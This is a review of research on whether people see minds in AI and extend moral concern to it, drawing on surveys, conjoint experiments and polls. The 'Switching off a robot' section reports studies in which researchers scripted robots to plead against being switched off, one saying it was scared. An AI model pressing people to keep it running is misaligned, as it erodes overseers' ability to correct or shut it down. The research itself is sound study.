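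Other surveys seem to show much more belief in machine minds. Ladak and colleagues cite an AIMS finding that 10% of US adults in 2023 believed ChatGPT was sentient. The average rating can still be near zero when a minority takes the possibility seriously. If 90 out of 100 people rate ChatGPT's experience at 0 and the other 10 rate it at 50, the average is only 5, about the same as Roomba's.

In 2023, nearly one in five people said that some existing AI was sentient, about twice as many as said so of ChatGPT. Roughly half of them must have been thinking of another system, perhaps a more advanced one that they supposed some laboratory had built. Believing that some AI is sentient therefore doesn't reliably indicate how people see the chatbots they use.

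In June 2022, between the first two AIMS waves, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, describe the worldwide discussion that followed and Google's dismissal of him. Yet belief that some AI was sentient barely changed between the two waves.

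Direct contact with AI may influence people more than news about it. Ladak and colleagues describe a study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both experience and agency after seeing its responses to three short prompts. Regular users may likewise come to see more mind in chatbots, but the effect of reading three good answers may last only a few minutes. In data collected by Ladak and colleagues, participants who were more familiar with AI attributed slightly more moral patiency to it. Familiarity may have raised their concern, or people who already liked AI may have sought it out.

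### Which comes first, mind or concern

People can come to care about a being before they decide whether it can feel. For example, someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year may become attached to it and only then conclude that it has feelings. The theory assumes the opposite order, in which people first decide whether a being can feel and then decide how much it matters.

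Experiments suggest that the way an AI is treated can affect how much of a mind people see in it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites research in which people attributed a mind and the capacity for pain to digital avatars that had been harmed. It also cites a study in which participants saw more of a mind in a robot after imagining people being kind to it, even though the robot's abilities had not changed. People may attribute feelings to the avatar or robot because stories about cruelty or kindness usually involve a victim or recipient who can feel.

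Theriault and Young describe a more general version of this idea, called dyadic completion. A typical moral wrong involves someone who acts and someone who suffers, so people who see only one of the two tend to infer the other. This could affect surveys as well as experiments. For example, respondents who have just read several statements about torturing robots may give a robot a higher score when they are next asked what it can feel.

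People may also see more of a mind in a machine when they want to understand it. In one study that Theriault and Young describe, participants watched videos of robots doing tasks such as clearing dishes. Those who could earn a bonus by predicting what the robots would do next saw more consciousness, intention and emotion in them than those who only watched. People who rely on an AI at work have a similar reason to predict its behaviour, so they may see more of a mind in it without caring about it more.

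The Corion experiments show that perceiving a mind can change moral concern, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random and everyone read the same story about the unfair boss. Moral concern could also change whether people perceive a mind, and the two could reinforce each other. If a law or a company's rules required people to treat companion robots gently, doing so might persuade some people that the robots can feel.

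A survey correlation between perceived mind and moral concern can reflect influence in both directions, as well as anything else that affects both answers. Respondents who rate everything highly will produce a correlation, as will people who like robots. Personality can also produce one. Theriault and Young report that people with more psychopathic traits see less capacity for experience in other beings. They may care less because they don't notice suffering, or look for it less because they don't care.

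Ladak and colleagues' regression therefore doesn't reliably predict how much moral concern would rise if people came to believe that AIs can feel. In the second Corion experiment, the sentience description raised perceived sentience by about 63 points out of 100. At the regression's rate of 0.43 points of moral patiency per point of experience, moral concern would have risen by about 27 points. The treatment score rose by only 0.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 6 points out of 100. Some of this shortfall arose because the experiment asked about AIs in general, and the two studies also used different questions, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the regression's rate as the size of a causal effect.

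A better test would survey the same people several times, which AIMS does not do, to see whether belief in an AI's feelings tends to grow before or after moral concern does.

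## How appearance and behaviour change moral concern

People can only judge an AI's feelings from how it looks and behaves, or from what others tell them about it. Changing its body or behaviour might therefore change how much moral concern it receives. The 2023 AIMS survey gives a first clue. The Sentience Institute asked US adults how much moral concern they thought they should show for eleven kinds of AI, on a slider from 1 ("less concern") to 5 ("more concern"). The table gives the averages that Anthis and colleagues published and the sort of body each AI's name suggests.

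| Kind of AI | Average concern | Body the name suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact digital copies of human brains | 3.43 | None |
| Human-like companion robots | 3.34 | Human-like |
| Human-like retail robots | 3.11 | Human-like |
| Animal-like companion robots | 3.10 | Animal-like |
| Exact digital copies of animals | 3.07 | None or on-screen |
| AI personal assistants | 3.02 | None |
| Complex language algorithms | 2.90 | None |
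| Machine-like factory production robots | 2.78 | Machine-like |
| Machine-like cleaning robots | 2.66 | Machine-like |
| Virtual avatars | 2.63 | On-screen |
| AI video game characters | 2.46 | On-screen |

The standard errors are just under 0.04, so gaps of less than about 0.1 mean little. Because the scale has no point for "no concern", the averages rank the systems but do not show whether respondents thought any of them deserved much concern.

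Human-like and animal-like AIs mostly rank above machine-like and virtual ones, but the AIs named differ in several ways at once. A human-like companion robot has a human shape and a social job, and respondents probably imagine it behaving warmly. A factory robot has none of these traits, so any of them could explain why it scored 0.56 points lower. A copied human brain has no body but presumably has a human mind. A virtual avatar may look perfectly human but still ranks near the bottom, perhaps because people think of it as a picture that somebody else controls.

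Some pairs allow a fairer comparison. Companion robots scored 0.23 points higher than retail robots when both were human-like, and human-like companions scored 0.24 points higher than animal-like ones. Respondents may still have assumed that these machines had different minds as well as different jobs or bodies. The name alone may also matter, since an "AI personal assistant" scored 0.12 points higher than a "complex language algorithm", although a chatbot can be both.

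### Experiments on single features

In their review, Harris and Anthis found that people give more moral consideration to artificial entities that look human, seem to have emotions or other mental capacities, act autonomously, or respond verbally when someone harms them. People also give more consideration when alone than when in a group.

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* describes several experiments with robots. In one, people felt more empathy for a robot, and were more willing to help it, when it looked more human. In another, children gave more moral consideration to a robot dog that seemed to move by itself than to one that a person controlled. In others, people gave more consideration to visibly damaged robots than to undamaged ones. The evidence on intelligence is mixed. In one study, people told to damage a robot were less destructive when the robot was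 more intelligent, but another study found that a robot's capacity to think did not affect how much moral consideration it received.

These experiments cannot show which feature matters most. Appearance might have a larger effect in one study than autonomy has in another only because the first study used a vivid film and the second used a dull paragraph. To compare the features, researchers need to vary them all in the same study.

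### How a conjoint experiment separates the features

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* reports a conjoint experiment, which varies many features at random, with 1,163 US residents recruited through Prolific. Each participant saw 13 pairs of descriptions of "artificial beings" and chose the one in each pair that it would be more morally wrong to harm. For example, one machine might express emotions "to a great extent" but have no physical body, while the other had a human-like body but expressed no emotions. The experiment covered eleven features, but each participant saw only seven, to keep the task manageable.

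The descriptions covered behaviour, such as expressing emotions, and did not mention inner states, such as feeling them. The researchers chose this wording because some people believe that no AI could ever feel. Participants who thought an AI could feel were free to infer feelings from the behaviour.

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, proposed a way to summarise such choices, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one feature changes from a baseline level to another and the profile's other features stay the same. The average covers all respondents, all combinations of the other features, and all the rival profiles that might appear beside this one. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, give a formula that,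 in slightly simpler notation, is:

$$\text{AMCE} = E_A\left[\bar{Y}(\ell, A) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the level being studied, such as expressing emotions to a great extent, and ℓ₀ is the baseline, such as expressing no emotions. A is a random combination of the other features, and Ȳ(ℓ, A) is the probability that people choose a profile with level ℓ and that combination. E_A is the average over all combinations.

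Nobody could show every respondent every combination, but random assignment makes that unnecessary. As Molitor and colleagues explain, if the features vary independently, the AMCE equals a simple difference:

$$\text{AMCE} = E[Y \mid \ell] - E[Y \mid \ell_0]$$

Y is 1 if the respondent chose the profile and 0 if not. The AMCE is therefore the share of new-level profiles that respondents chose minus the share of baseline-level profiles that they chose.

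Suppose machines differ only in whether they express emotions and whether they have a human-like body. People make 200 choices, each between two machines, so there are 400 profiles, 100 of each of the four types. The table shows invented numbers for how many profiles of each type people chose.

| | No body | Human-like body | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expresses emotions | 51 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 122 of 200 (61%) |
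| Expresses none | 33 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 78 of 200 (39%) |
| Difference | 18 points | 26 points | 22 points |

Expressing emotions makes a machine 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it has no body and 26 points more likely if it has one, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of expressing emotions is 22 points. This is also the difference between the 61% of machines chosen among those that express emotions and the 39% chosen among those that don't. People chose 58% of the machines with a body and 42% of those without, so the AMCE of having a body is 16 points.

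The subtraction works only because emotions and bodies are independent. If 90% of the emotional machines had human-like bodies but only 10% of the unemotional ones did, and people chose each combination of emotion and body as often as before, they would choose 69% of the emotional machines and 34% of the others. That 35-point gap would exaggerate the effect of emotions, because bodies would account for part of it. The AIMS ranking has the same problem, since the companion robots on its list probably suggest both a friendly manner and a lifelike body.

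A feature with a small AMCE may still matter a great deal in some combinations or to some respondents, as *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes that the AMCE's sign can also differ from what the majority prefers, because the measure combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength. For example, if a human-like body made 40 people 40 points more likely to choose a machine and 60 people 5 points less likely, the AMCE would be +13 points, even though most of them became less likely to choose it.

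### Which features mattered most

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* found statistically significant effects for all eleven features. The table gives the AMCEs for ten of them in percentage points, with margins of error of about two points. The baseline is "not at all" for most features, "somewhat" for intelligence, and no physical body for the feature describing the AI's body.

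| Feature | "Somewhat" | "To a great extent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on moral judgments | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Physical body | 6.6 (robot-like) | 15.9 (human-like) |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
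| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence | Baseline | 8.4 |

The eleventh feature was the machine's purpose. Participants were 8.2 points less likely to choose subjects of scientific experiments than machines for social companionship. The gap was 9.9 points for machines that worked for a business and 11.5 points for machines for entertainment.

Moral judgment and expressing emotions had the largest effects, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. If the three levels of emotional expression appeared equally often, participants chose about 61% of the machines that expressed emotions to a great extent and 39% of those that expressed none, so the other features still influenced many choices.

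Intelligence may matter about as much as cooperation and recognising emotions, although it looks least important in the table. Its figure covers only the step from "somewhat" to "to a great extent", and the same step added 7.7 points for cooperation and 7.5 for recognising emotions.

The effect sizes also depend on how the researchers paired the machines. They designed the pairs so that the two machines differed on a three-level feature 80% of the time, compared with 67% if the levels had been independent. Differing more often gives a feature more chances to affect the choice, so the design makes the effects of three-level features about a fifth larger. It should not change how those features rank against each other.

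A human-like body added 15.9 points and a robot-like body added 6.6, so looking human accounted for about 9 points. The researchers doubt that people simply inferred a mind from the human shape, because the profiles included other signs of a mind, such as expressing emotions. But participants saw only seven features each, and a human-like body may have suggested capacities that the profile did not mention. Participants may also have found it easier to imagine harm to something with a physical body. When the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, nearly half said they had picked the AI that seemed more human, and most understood "harm" to include psychological damage.

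Four of the five largest effects came from features the researchers call prosocial: moral judgment, cooperation, and expressing and recognising emotions. The researchers suggest that people feel threatened by AIs and give the most consideration to those with good intentions. The effect of expressing emotions is weak evidence for this, because a machine might express rage, and even friendly emotions may matter mainly as signs that it can feel. The effect of cooperation is better evidence, since a machine can cooperate without feeling anything. Cooperation also had a larger effect than trying to avoid damage, which is a stronger sign of pain. But people may have wanted to spare the cooperative machine because it was more useful to them.

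People's ratings of which features matter only partly predicted those features' effects in the experiment. In a pretest, people rated the importance of 24 features and put cooperation first and human language fourth, but language had one of the smaller effects. Because the experiment used forced choices, its results cannot show how much participants cared about the machines overall.

### Switching off a robot

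Choosing between two descriptions has no consequences for the respondent, and no machine is present to react. Two laboratory studies instead tested what people do when a robot asks them not to switch it off.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had participants play the puzzle game Mastermind with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. Most participants had links to Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. The robot gave either good or bad advice and was polite or pushy. After eight minutes, an experimenter told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off with a dial. According to the instructions, this would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

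All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. The table shows how long they took on average.

| | Pushy robot | Polite robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad advice | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Good advice | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the clever, polite robot as the stupid, pushy one. But only eight people met the clever, polite robot, and their times varied so much that one or two slow participants could account for much of the difference. Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with results from such small groups. People may also have hesitated because they were curious about what the robot would say next. Every robot begged not to be switched off, so the study cannot show whether begging made a difference.

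In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond to a robot that begs. At the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that was either chatty or businesslike. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was scared.

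Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. The plea clearly made a difference, but the sample is too small to show precisely how much. The true share of people who would leave a pleading robot on could be from about 19% to 45%.

Some of those who left it on said that they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice, so not all 13 acted out of moral concern. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference to the decision. Among those who switched off the pleading robot, people who had met the businesslike version took longer on average (14.4 seconds) than those who had met the chatty one (6.2 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden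 show of emotion clashed with the robot's earlier businesslike manner, so some of the delay may have been surprise rather than sympathy.

Nobody spared the robot in the Dutch study, although switching it off would supposedly erase it forever. The German study had a different result, probably in part because its participants were given a choice, while the Dutch participants were told to switch the robot off. Horstmann and colleagues also describe a version of Milgram's obedience experiment in which every participant showed compassion for a robot but still gave it the maximum electric shock when told to. In the comparable original, only 40% had done so to a human. People may therefore sincerely feel for a machine but do very little to protect it when someone in charge wants otherwise.

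Signing a petition is closer to political support than sparing a single robot. Anthis and colleagues describe a study by Spence and colleagues (2018) in which 167 undergraduates watched a video appeal for signatures on a robot rights petition. The speaker was a robot for some of them and a human for the rest. Overall, 46% said they would sign, with no significant difference between the two groups. With about 80 students in each group, a difference of up to 15 points could easily have gone undetected. Saying they would sign was also easier than signing, and the request came only by video.

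### Chatbots and companion apps

Most of the AI systems that people talk to have no body, so findings about robots may not apply to them. Some evidence suggests that a body is not essential to moral concern. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* notes that Lima and colleagues' respondents supported rights for "AIs" about as much as for "robots". In the AIMS ranking, personal assistants scored higher than factory or cleaning robots. In the conjoint results, expressing emotions had a larger effect (22.1 points) than a human-like body (15.9). If the effects add up, an emotional AI without a body should score about 6 points higher than an unemotional one that looks human.

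Among the AIs that Ladak and colleagues compared, the robot dog Jennie received the most moral concern, and participants saw almost no feeling in ChatGPT. The conjoint experiment would suggest more concern for chatbots, since they use human language, cooperate, and can write as if they had feelings. But a conjoint experiment only compares AIs with one another, so a feature can raise concern for a chatbot above that for other machines and still leave it far below concern for an ant. Participants may also have known that a chatbot's friendly words come from training on human writing, a fact the experiment's short descriptions did not mention.

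Respondents in the 2023 AIMS surveys also attributed less of a mind to large language models than to AIs in general. On a scale from 0 to 100, Anthis and colleagues report average ratings for feelings of 31.9 for language models and 36.5 for current AIs in general. For analytical thinking, the averages were 57.7 and 67.1. The figures come from two different samples, and many people in the spring of 2023 may not have connected "large language models" with ChatGPT. Respondents rated language models higher on the ability to be friendly with humans (51.4) than on self-awareness (41.1). Friendliness resembles the cooperation that raised moral concern in the conjoint experiment, so it may also raise concern for chatbots.

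Companion apps combine several of the features that raised concern, since they exist for companionship, express emotions and respond to their users' emotions. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* describes a study of the companion chatbot Replika in which some users felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app, or about not giving it enough emotional support. This shows that a system without a physical body can provoke moral feelings, but not how often it does. People who use a companion app have chosen a relationship with a machine, so they are not typical of the public. Their guilt also does not prove that they think the app can suffer, since someone may feel guilty about throwing away a childhood toy while knowing that it feels nothing.

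The game in which participants gave up small bonuses rather than harm GPT-4o is closer to the switch-off studies. It suggests that some people will spare an AI they cannot see. But the laboratory robots pleaded aloud, and participants could see their face or body. The same words might have less effect as text on a screen, and more if a chatbot speaks them in a convincing voice.

A developer can give a chatbot warmer language or a voice without changing whether it can feel anything. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that designers should make AI systems provoke reactions that match their real moral status. An emotional design could lead people to spend money and effort on the welfare of a system that feels nothing, and could distress users who believe they owe it something. A cold, machine-like design could lead people to ignore a system that can suffer. Public concern could therefore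 change after a software update, which makes a survey about today's chatbots a poor guide to how people will feel about later ones.

### When looking human puts people off

A human-like body raised concern in the conjoint experiment, but it can also make people uneasy. People tend to warm to robots as they become more human-like, until the robots are nearly but not quite human and many people find them creepy, a dip known as the uncanny valley. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* cites research by Gray and Wegner that traces the creepiness to the emotions people perceive in the machine. Behaviour that makes harming a robot seem more wrong may therefore also make people less willing to have it around.

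These reactions are compatible, since someone may refuse to have a lifelike android in the house and still think it cruel to torment one. A low score for "acceptance" is therefore evidence of low moral concern only if the question was about how people should treat the machine. But human-likeness does not reliably protect machines from bad treatment. The same paper cites a study in which people were more abusive towards more human-like AIs.

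The conjoint experiment could not have detected an uncanny valley. It described bodies in a few words and showed no pictures, so participants may have taken "human-like" to mean anything from a shop mannequin to a perfect human replica. It also included no body type between robot-like and human-like, which is where the dip would be.

Human-like machines can make people uneasy because of their autonomy as well as their looks. Złotowski and colleagues found that people had more negative attitudes towards autonomous robots than towards robots under human control, partly because they saw the autonomous ones as a threat to jobs and to human uniqueness. A robot that nobody could tell from a human might seem an even greater threat to that uniqueness, however well it behaved.

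## Which people are more and less willing, and why

People disagree about what moral or legal consideration AI deserves partly because of beliefs they already held, such as that only living things can feel or that AI is dangerous. Age, politics and nationality may matter too, although there is less evidence for those.

### Robots that pass for human

Beliefs about material are easiest to see when people judge a robot that they could not otherwise tell from a human. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on such robots with participants from Prolific. In four of them, two groups saw the same picture of a person, but one group read that it showed a human and the other read that it showed an advanced robot. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

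| Experiment | Participants, all groups | What they rated | "Human" | "Robot" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 204 | Comfort with interacting | 7.01 | 5.67 |
| 2 | 301 | Comfort with shopping at a pharmacy that employs it | 9.11 | 5.35 |
| 2 | 301 | Consciousness and a soul | 8.60 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 201 | Service in a health shop | 6.83 | 5.27 |
| 3 | 201 | Consciousness, a soul, empathy and experience of meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 |
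| 5 | 610 | Service | 6.44 | 5.67 |

In the third experiment, participants who saw the employee as less of a living organism also thought it had less consciousness and empathy, and participants who thought it had less of these capacities expected worse service. De Freitas and colleagues call this tendency "anti-robot speciesism". They argue that people deny such robots human capacities when it suits them, rather than assessing the robots rationally.

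That conclusion is stronger than the first experiments can support. Participants read that the robots looked, moved and talked like humans, which doesn't settle whether the robots were conscious. Caviola (2025) notes in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that only 33% of philosophers endorse functionalism, roughly the view that the right kind of information processing is enough for a mind. Participants could therefore reasonably doubt that the robots were conscious. Someone may also prefer a human pharmacist without thinking that a robot pharmacist deserves worse treatment.

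In the fifth experiment, people differed considerably in how much lower they rated a robot's service than a human's. Two days beforehand, participants had rated statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". About 65% of them scored above 4.4 on the resulting 0–10 scale, and this group rated the robot's service 1.27 points lower than the human's. Among the other 35%, there was no significant difference. The robot's lower average rating therefore seems to come almost entirely from people who already ranked robots below humans. However, other participants first believed that the employee was human and then learned that it was a robot. They gave it low ratings whatever their score on the scale, perhaps because they disliked the deception.

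### When people benefit from a robot's work

Only the sixth experiment measured moral concern. Its 519 participants watched a video of a supposed robot and read that nobody could tell it from a human, physically or mentally. One group also read that these robots work in radioactive mines, where the radiation eventually kills them. This group's moral concern for the robots averaged 35.3 out of 100, compared with 51.1 among people who read nothing about mines. Another group, which read that the robots slowly wear out and die, averaged 49.5, so mentioning death alone made little difference.

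The people who read about the mines also thought the robots were less able to understand harm (40.1 versus 47.2). De Freitas and colleagues compare this with how people who eat meat tend to play down what animals can feel. In one study, people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when the researchers described them as food.

But according to the researchers' analysis, lower ratings of the robots' minds account for only 4.2 points of the 15.8-point drop in concern. Much of the rest may come from the belief that it is better for a robot to die in a mine than for a human to. Concern was measured by asking whether it would be wrong to let the robot die "when it can be avoided", and a participant could reasonably have answered no if the alternative was to send people.

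People who gain from an AI's work may be less willing to protect it. Caviola lists several drawbacks that could make people resist the idea of sentient AI, including more expensive products and wages that would go to machines instead of humans. Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025), in *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, expect economic factors to shape opinion, as they have with animals. Most people would currently lose little if AIs were protected, so current surveys may miss much of this resistance.

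### Substratism and doubts about machine feeling

Some people may give AIs little moral weight because they think silicon cannot feel. Others may accept that an AI feels as much as a human does and still give its feelings less weight because of what it is made of, which is substratism in the strict sense. New evidence about machine consciousness could change the minds of the first group but should not affect the second group's view.

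Questionnaires rarely separate prejudice against machines from the belief that no machine will ever feel anything. Either could lead a respondent to agree that robots will always count for less than humans. Telling people to assume that the AI can feel doesn't fully solve the problem. Caviola describes a study in which he and Allen told participants that a "digital human" had exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as a biological one. Participants still credited it with only about half as much sentience.

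This makes some earlier results harder to interpret. When Martínez and Winter asked Americans to assume that sentient AI exists, respondents wanted just over half as much legal protection for it as for humans in their own country (50.0 against 93.7). Unprejudiced people would give roughly this answer if they privately believed the AI felt half as much as a human, but so would people who believed it felt as much as a human and discounted its feelings by half. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask respondents how much they think the AI feels, then look only at those who think it feels as much as a human.

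### The artificial colleague and the ant

In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola tested what might convince people that an AI is conscious. Across five experiments, 3,455 participants imagined dealing with future AIs that behaved, looked and functioned just like humans. On average, they rated even the most advanced AIs about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee or a human. These ratings are only about consciousness, so they don't show that people would give an ant more moral consideration than an artificial human.

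Caviola describes an earlier version of the study in which participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with Emma, a warm and friendly new colleague. They then learned that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Even so, 70% of participants rated an ant's feelings above hers. Her ratings rose only slightly if participants imagined knowing her for a year, or if she was an exact digital copy of a human brain or had a lifelike robotic body.

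Many participants gave the lack of biology as a reason for their doubts, but a version of Emma with a biological body and a chip in place of her brain did no better than the other versions. For these participants, a biological body apparently did not make up for an artificial brain.

In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, people credited an AI with more consciousness when it had gradually developed out of a human and kept that person's memories and other psychological traits. This was the largest effect in the paper, and it suggests that where a mind comes from matters to people as well as what it is made of. Participants may have reasoned that the human was conscious to begin with and that nothing in the gradual change would have ended that consciousness.

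Expert opinion also helped, but only by about 5 points out of 100 in the earlier version. This matters for forecasts that the public will follow once scientists identify a conscious machine. But participants were reacting to one sentence about imaginary experts in a story, while real experts would make their case over years.

### Impossible, possible or unsure

People also disagree about whether AI could ever be conscious. In an article republished by Down To Earth in 2026, Caviola reports that when he and Ladak asked 1,202 US participants, 45% thought it impossible and 23% thought it possible, leaving about a third unsure.

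AIMS found noticeably less scepticism in 2024, when only 25% of its respondents said that AI sentience was impossible and 35% said that it was possible. The two surveys used different samples and different terms, but Ladak and Caviola asked about consciousness, which is broader than sentience and should have made their participants more open to the idea. Caviola points out that people seem more sceptical when they picture a particular AI than when they consider the question in the abstract. Someone who has just been unable to believe that Emma has feelings might well conclude that no AI could have any.

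Claims about today's AI vary even more. A study by the psychologist Clara Colombatto and Fleming found that two thirds of participants gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences, though Caviola notes that the median rating was only 16 on a scale from 0 to 100. University of Waterloo's *Is AI Conscious?* quotes Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". But a participant who gives a rating of 5 has only not ruled out that ChatGPT has experiences, and it would be a stretch to say that she believes it does.

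Specialists seem to be more open to the idea than the public. Caviola, in PRISM's *Transcript* of an interview with him, contrasts the public's doubts with the much higher estimates of experts he surveyed. He also warns that the expert survey was long and may have attracted people who already took the subject seriously.

### Whether fear reduces concern

At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. One might expect people who fear AI to have less sympathy for it.

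However, much of this fear is about what people will do with AI. When the same poll asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people who use AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears criminals using AI has no obvious reason to care less about whether AI can suffer.

People who perceive more risk from AI are more likely to support regulating it, according to Pauketat's summary of an analysis of AIMS data by Bullock and colleagues (2025). Trust in the government, in the AI industry and in AI systems also helped to predict support. The policies ranged from slowing AI development to banning data centres or the development of AI sentience. People can support such policies whether or not they care about AIs, which may be why support for caution and support for moral consideration were uncorrelated in the first AIMS wave.

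Experiments suggest that a single feature of an AI can raise both attitudes. Autonomy did so in experiments on the imaginary assistant Corion and, according to the Sentience Institute's summary, raised perceived threat more than sentience did.

In De Freitas and colleagues' fourth experiment, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard the argument for conscious robots were more interested in having a robot companion (3.50 against 1.87 out of 10). They also felt more strongly that robots blur the line between humans and machines (5.06 against 4.08), but the two groups' fears for jobs and safety hardly differed. Believing in machine minds may therefore make people feel that human uniqueness is threatened without making them feel unsafe. Wanting a robot companion is different from moral concern, however, and the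 professor's message had no clear effect on donations to a charity for robots.

Nationally, perceived threat and concern for specific kinds of AI both rose between 2021 and 2023. On this evidence, the two attitudes rise together more often than one rises as the other falls. But fear could still reduce concern without this showing up in simple comparisons, because people who see more of a mind in AI may be both more afraid of it and more concerned for it. The invented figures below show how this could happen among 200 people.

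| | Frightened people who are concerned for AI | Unfrightened people who are concerned for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See a mind in AI | 30 of 60 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| See no mind in AI | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 32 of 80 (40%) | 44 of 120 (37%) |

Among people who see a mind in AI, and among those who don't, people who fear AI are less likely to be concerned for it. Overall, though, they are slightly more likely to be concerned, because most of them see a mind in AI and people who do are more often concerned for it. An analysis of fear and concern therefore needs to compare people who see similar minds in AI.

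The relationship may also have changed. All these data come from before the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded the Quinnipiac poll. If people blame AIs in general for what a few do, frightening news about one system could reduce sympathy for the others.

### Age, race and party

The June 2026 poll, in which 11% of voters accepted eventual legal rights or personhood for AI, is the most recent to compare groups. The Center Square gives the number of respondents for each political group but not for each age or racial group.

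| Group | Respondents | Support for rights or personhood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 18 to 29 | Not given | 21% |
| Black respondents | Not given | 24% |
| Republicans | 915 | 11% |
| Democrats | 1,013 | 11% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 297 | About 12% |

If 15% of the 2,585 respondents were under 30, there were about 390 of them, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If 12% were Black, there were about 310 Black respondents, with a margin of about 5 points. Support in both groups would then be clearly above average, and support among people aged 30 or over would be only about 9%, less than half the figure for those under 30. Careless answers are unlikely to explain this age gap, because even if one in five young respondents had picked one of the three answers at random, support among the rest would still be about 18%.

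Age cannot explain much of the result for Black respondents either. Even if 30% of them were under 30, twice the share in the whole sample, age alone would raise their support by only about 2 points, and the actual gap is 13. The Center Square offers no explanation for the gap, and another poll should confirm it before anyone bases a theory on it. A large majority in both groups did not choose rights. Among Black respondents, 62% said that AI should always be a tool under human control.

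Using AIMS data, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that belief that some existing AI is sentient varied with age, but experience with AI was the strongest predictor in their analysis. Some of the difference between young and old may therefore come from how much they use AI. As with the link between familiarity and moral concern, it is unclear whether using AI changes people's views or people with such views use it more.

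The identical figures for the two parties rule out a large partisan gap in June 2026, but with samples of this size, the true difference could still be almost 3 points in either direction. When support is this low, 3 points is a large relative difference, since 12.5% is nearly a third more than 9.5%.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis's comparison of the two AIMS samples from 2024 weakly suggests a political or religious difference that the poll didn't find. Their model predicted more support for policies that benefit AIs in the Prolific sample, which was more liberal and less religious, although actual support there was lower. But the prediction also reflects other differences between the samples, such as education and contact with AI, so it can't show whether politics or religion matters by itself.

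Religion could affect these attitudes through beliefs about souls. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires a soul, and that only God gives souls, has a reason to doubt that any machine is conscious, however it behaves. But De Freitas and colleagues averaged ratings of souls and consciousness together, so their results do not show how many people reason this way. Not all religious traditions would lead to this conclusion. The same researchers note that people in cultures influenced by Shinto may perceive souls in inanimate objects.

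### Evidence from other countries

Researchers often suggest that people in Japan may be readier to accept machine minds. Caviola says that they are more inclined to attribute sentience or even souls to non-biological things. This general outlook need not lead to support for AI rights, because a person can believe that a doll or a tool has a spirit and treat it with respect, yet see no need for a law to protect it.

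Direct comparisons have found smaller differences than this would suggest. Caviola cites a 2008 study by Haslam and colleagues in which people in Australia, China and Italy all placed robots near the bottom of a scale of emotion. De Graaf and colleagues' work on robot rights also points to smaller differences. They later added people from the European Union and Asia to their American sample, and the published averages show these respondents' approximate answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

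| | Americans | Added respondents from the EU and Asia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing rights, such as energy and updates | 5.11 | About 4.9 |
| Sociopolitical rights, such as voting and property | 3.43 | About 3.5 |

These differences are tiny. But if Europeans were less favourable than Americans and Asians were more favourable, the two differences would partly cancel out. "Asia" also covers countries with very different religions and experience of robots.

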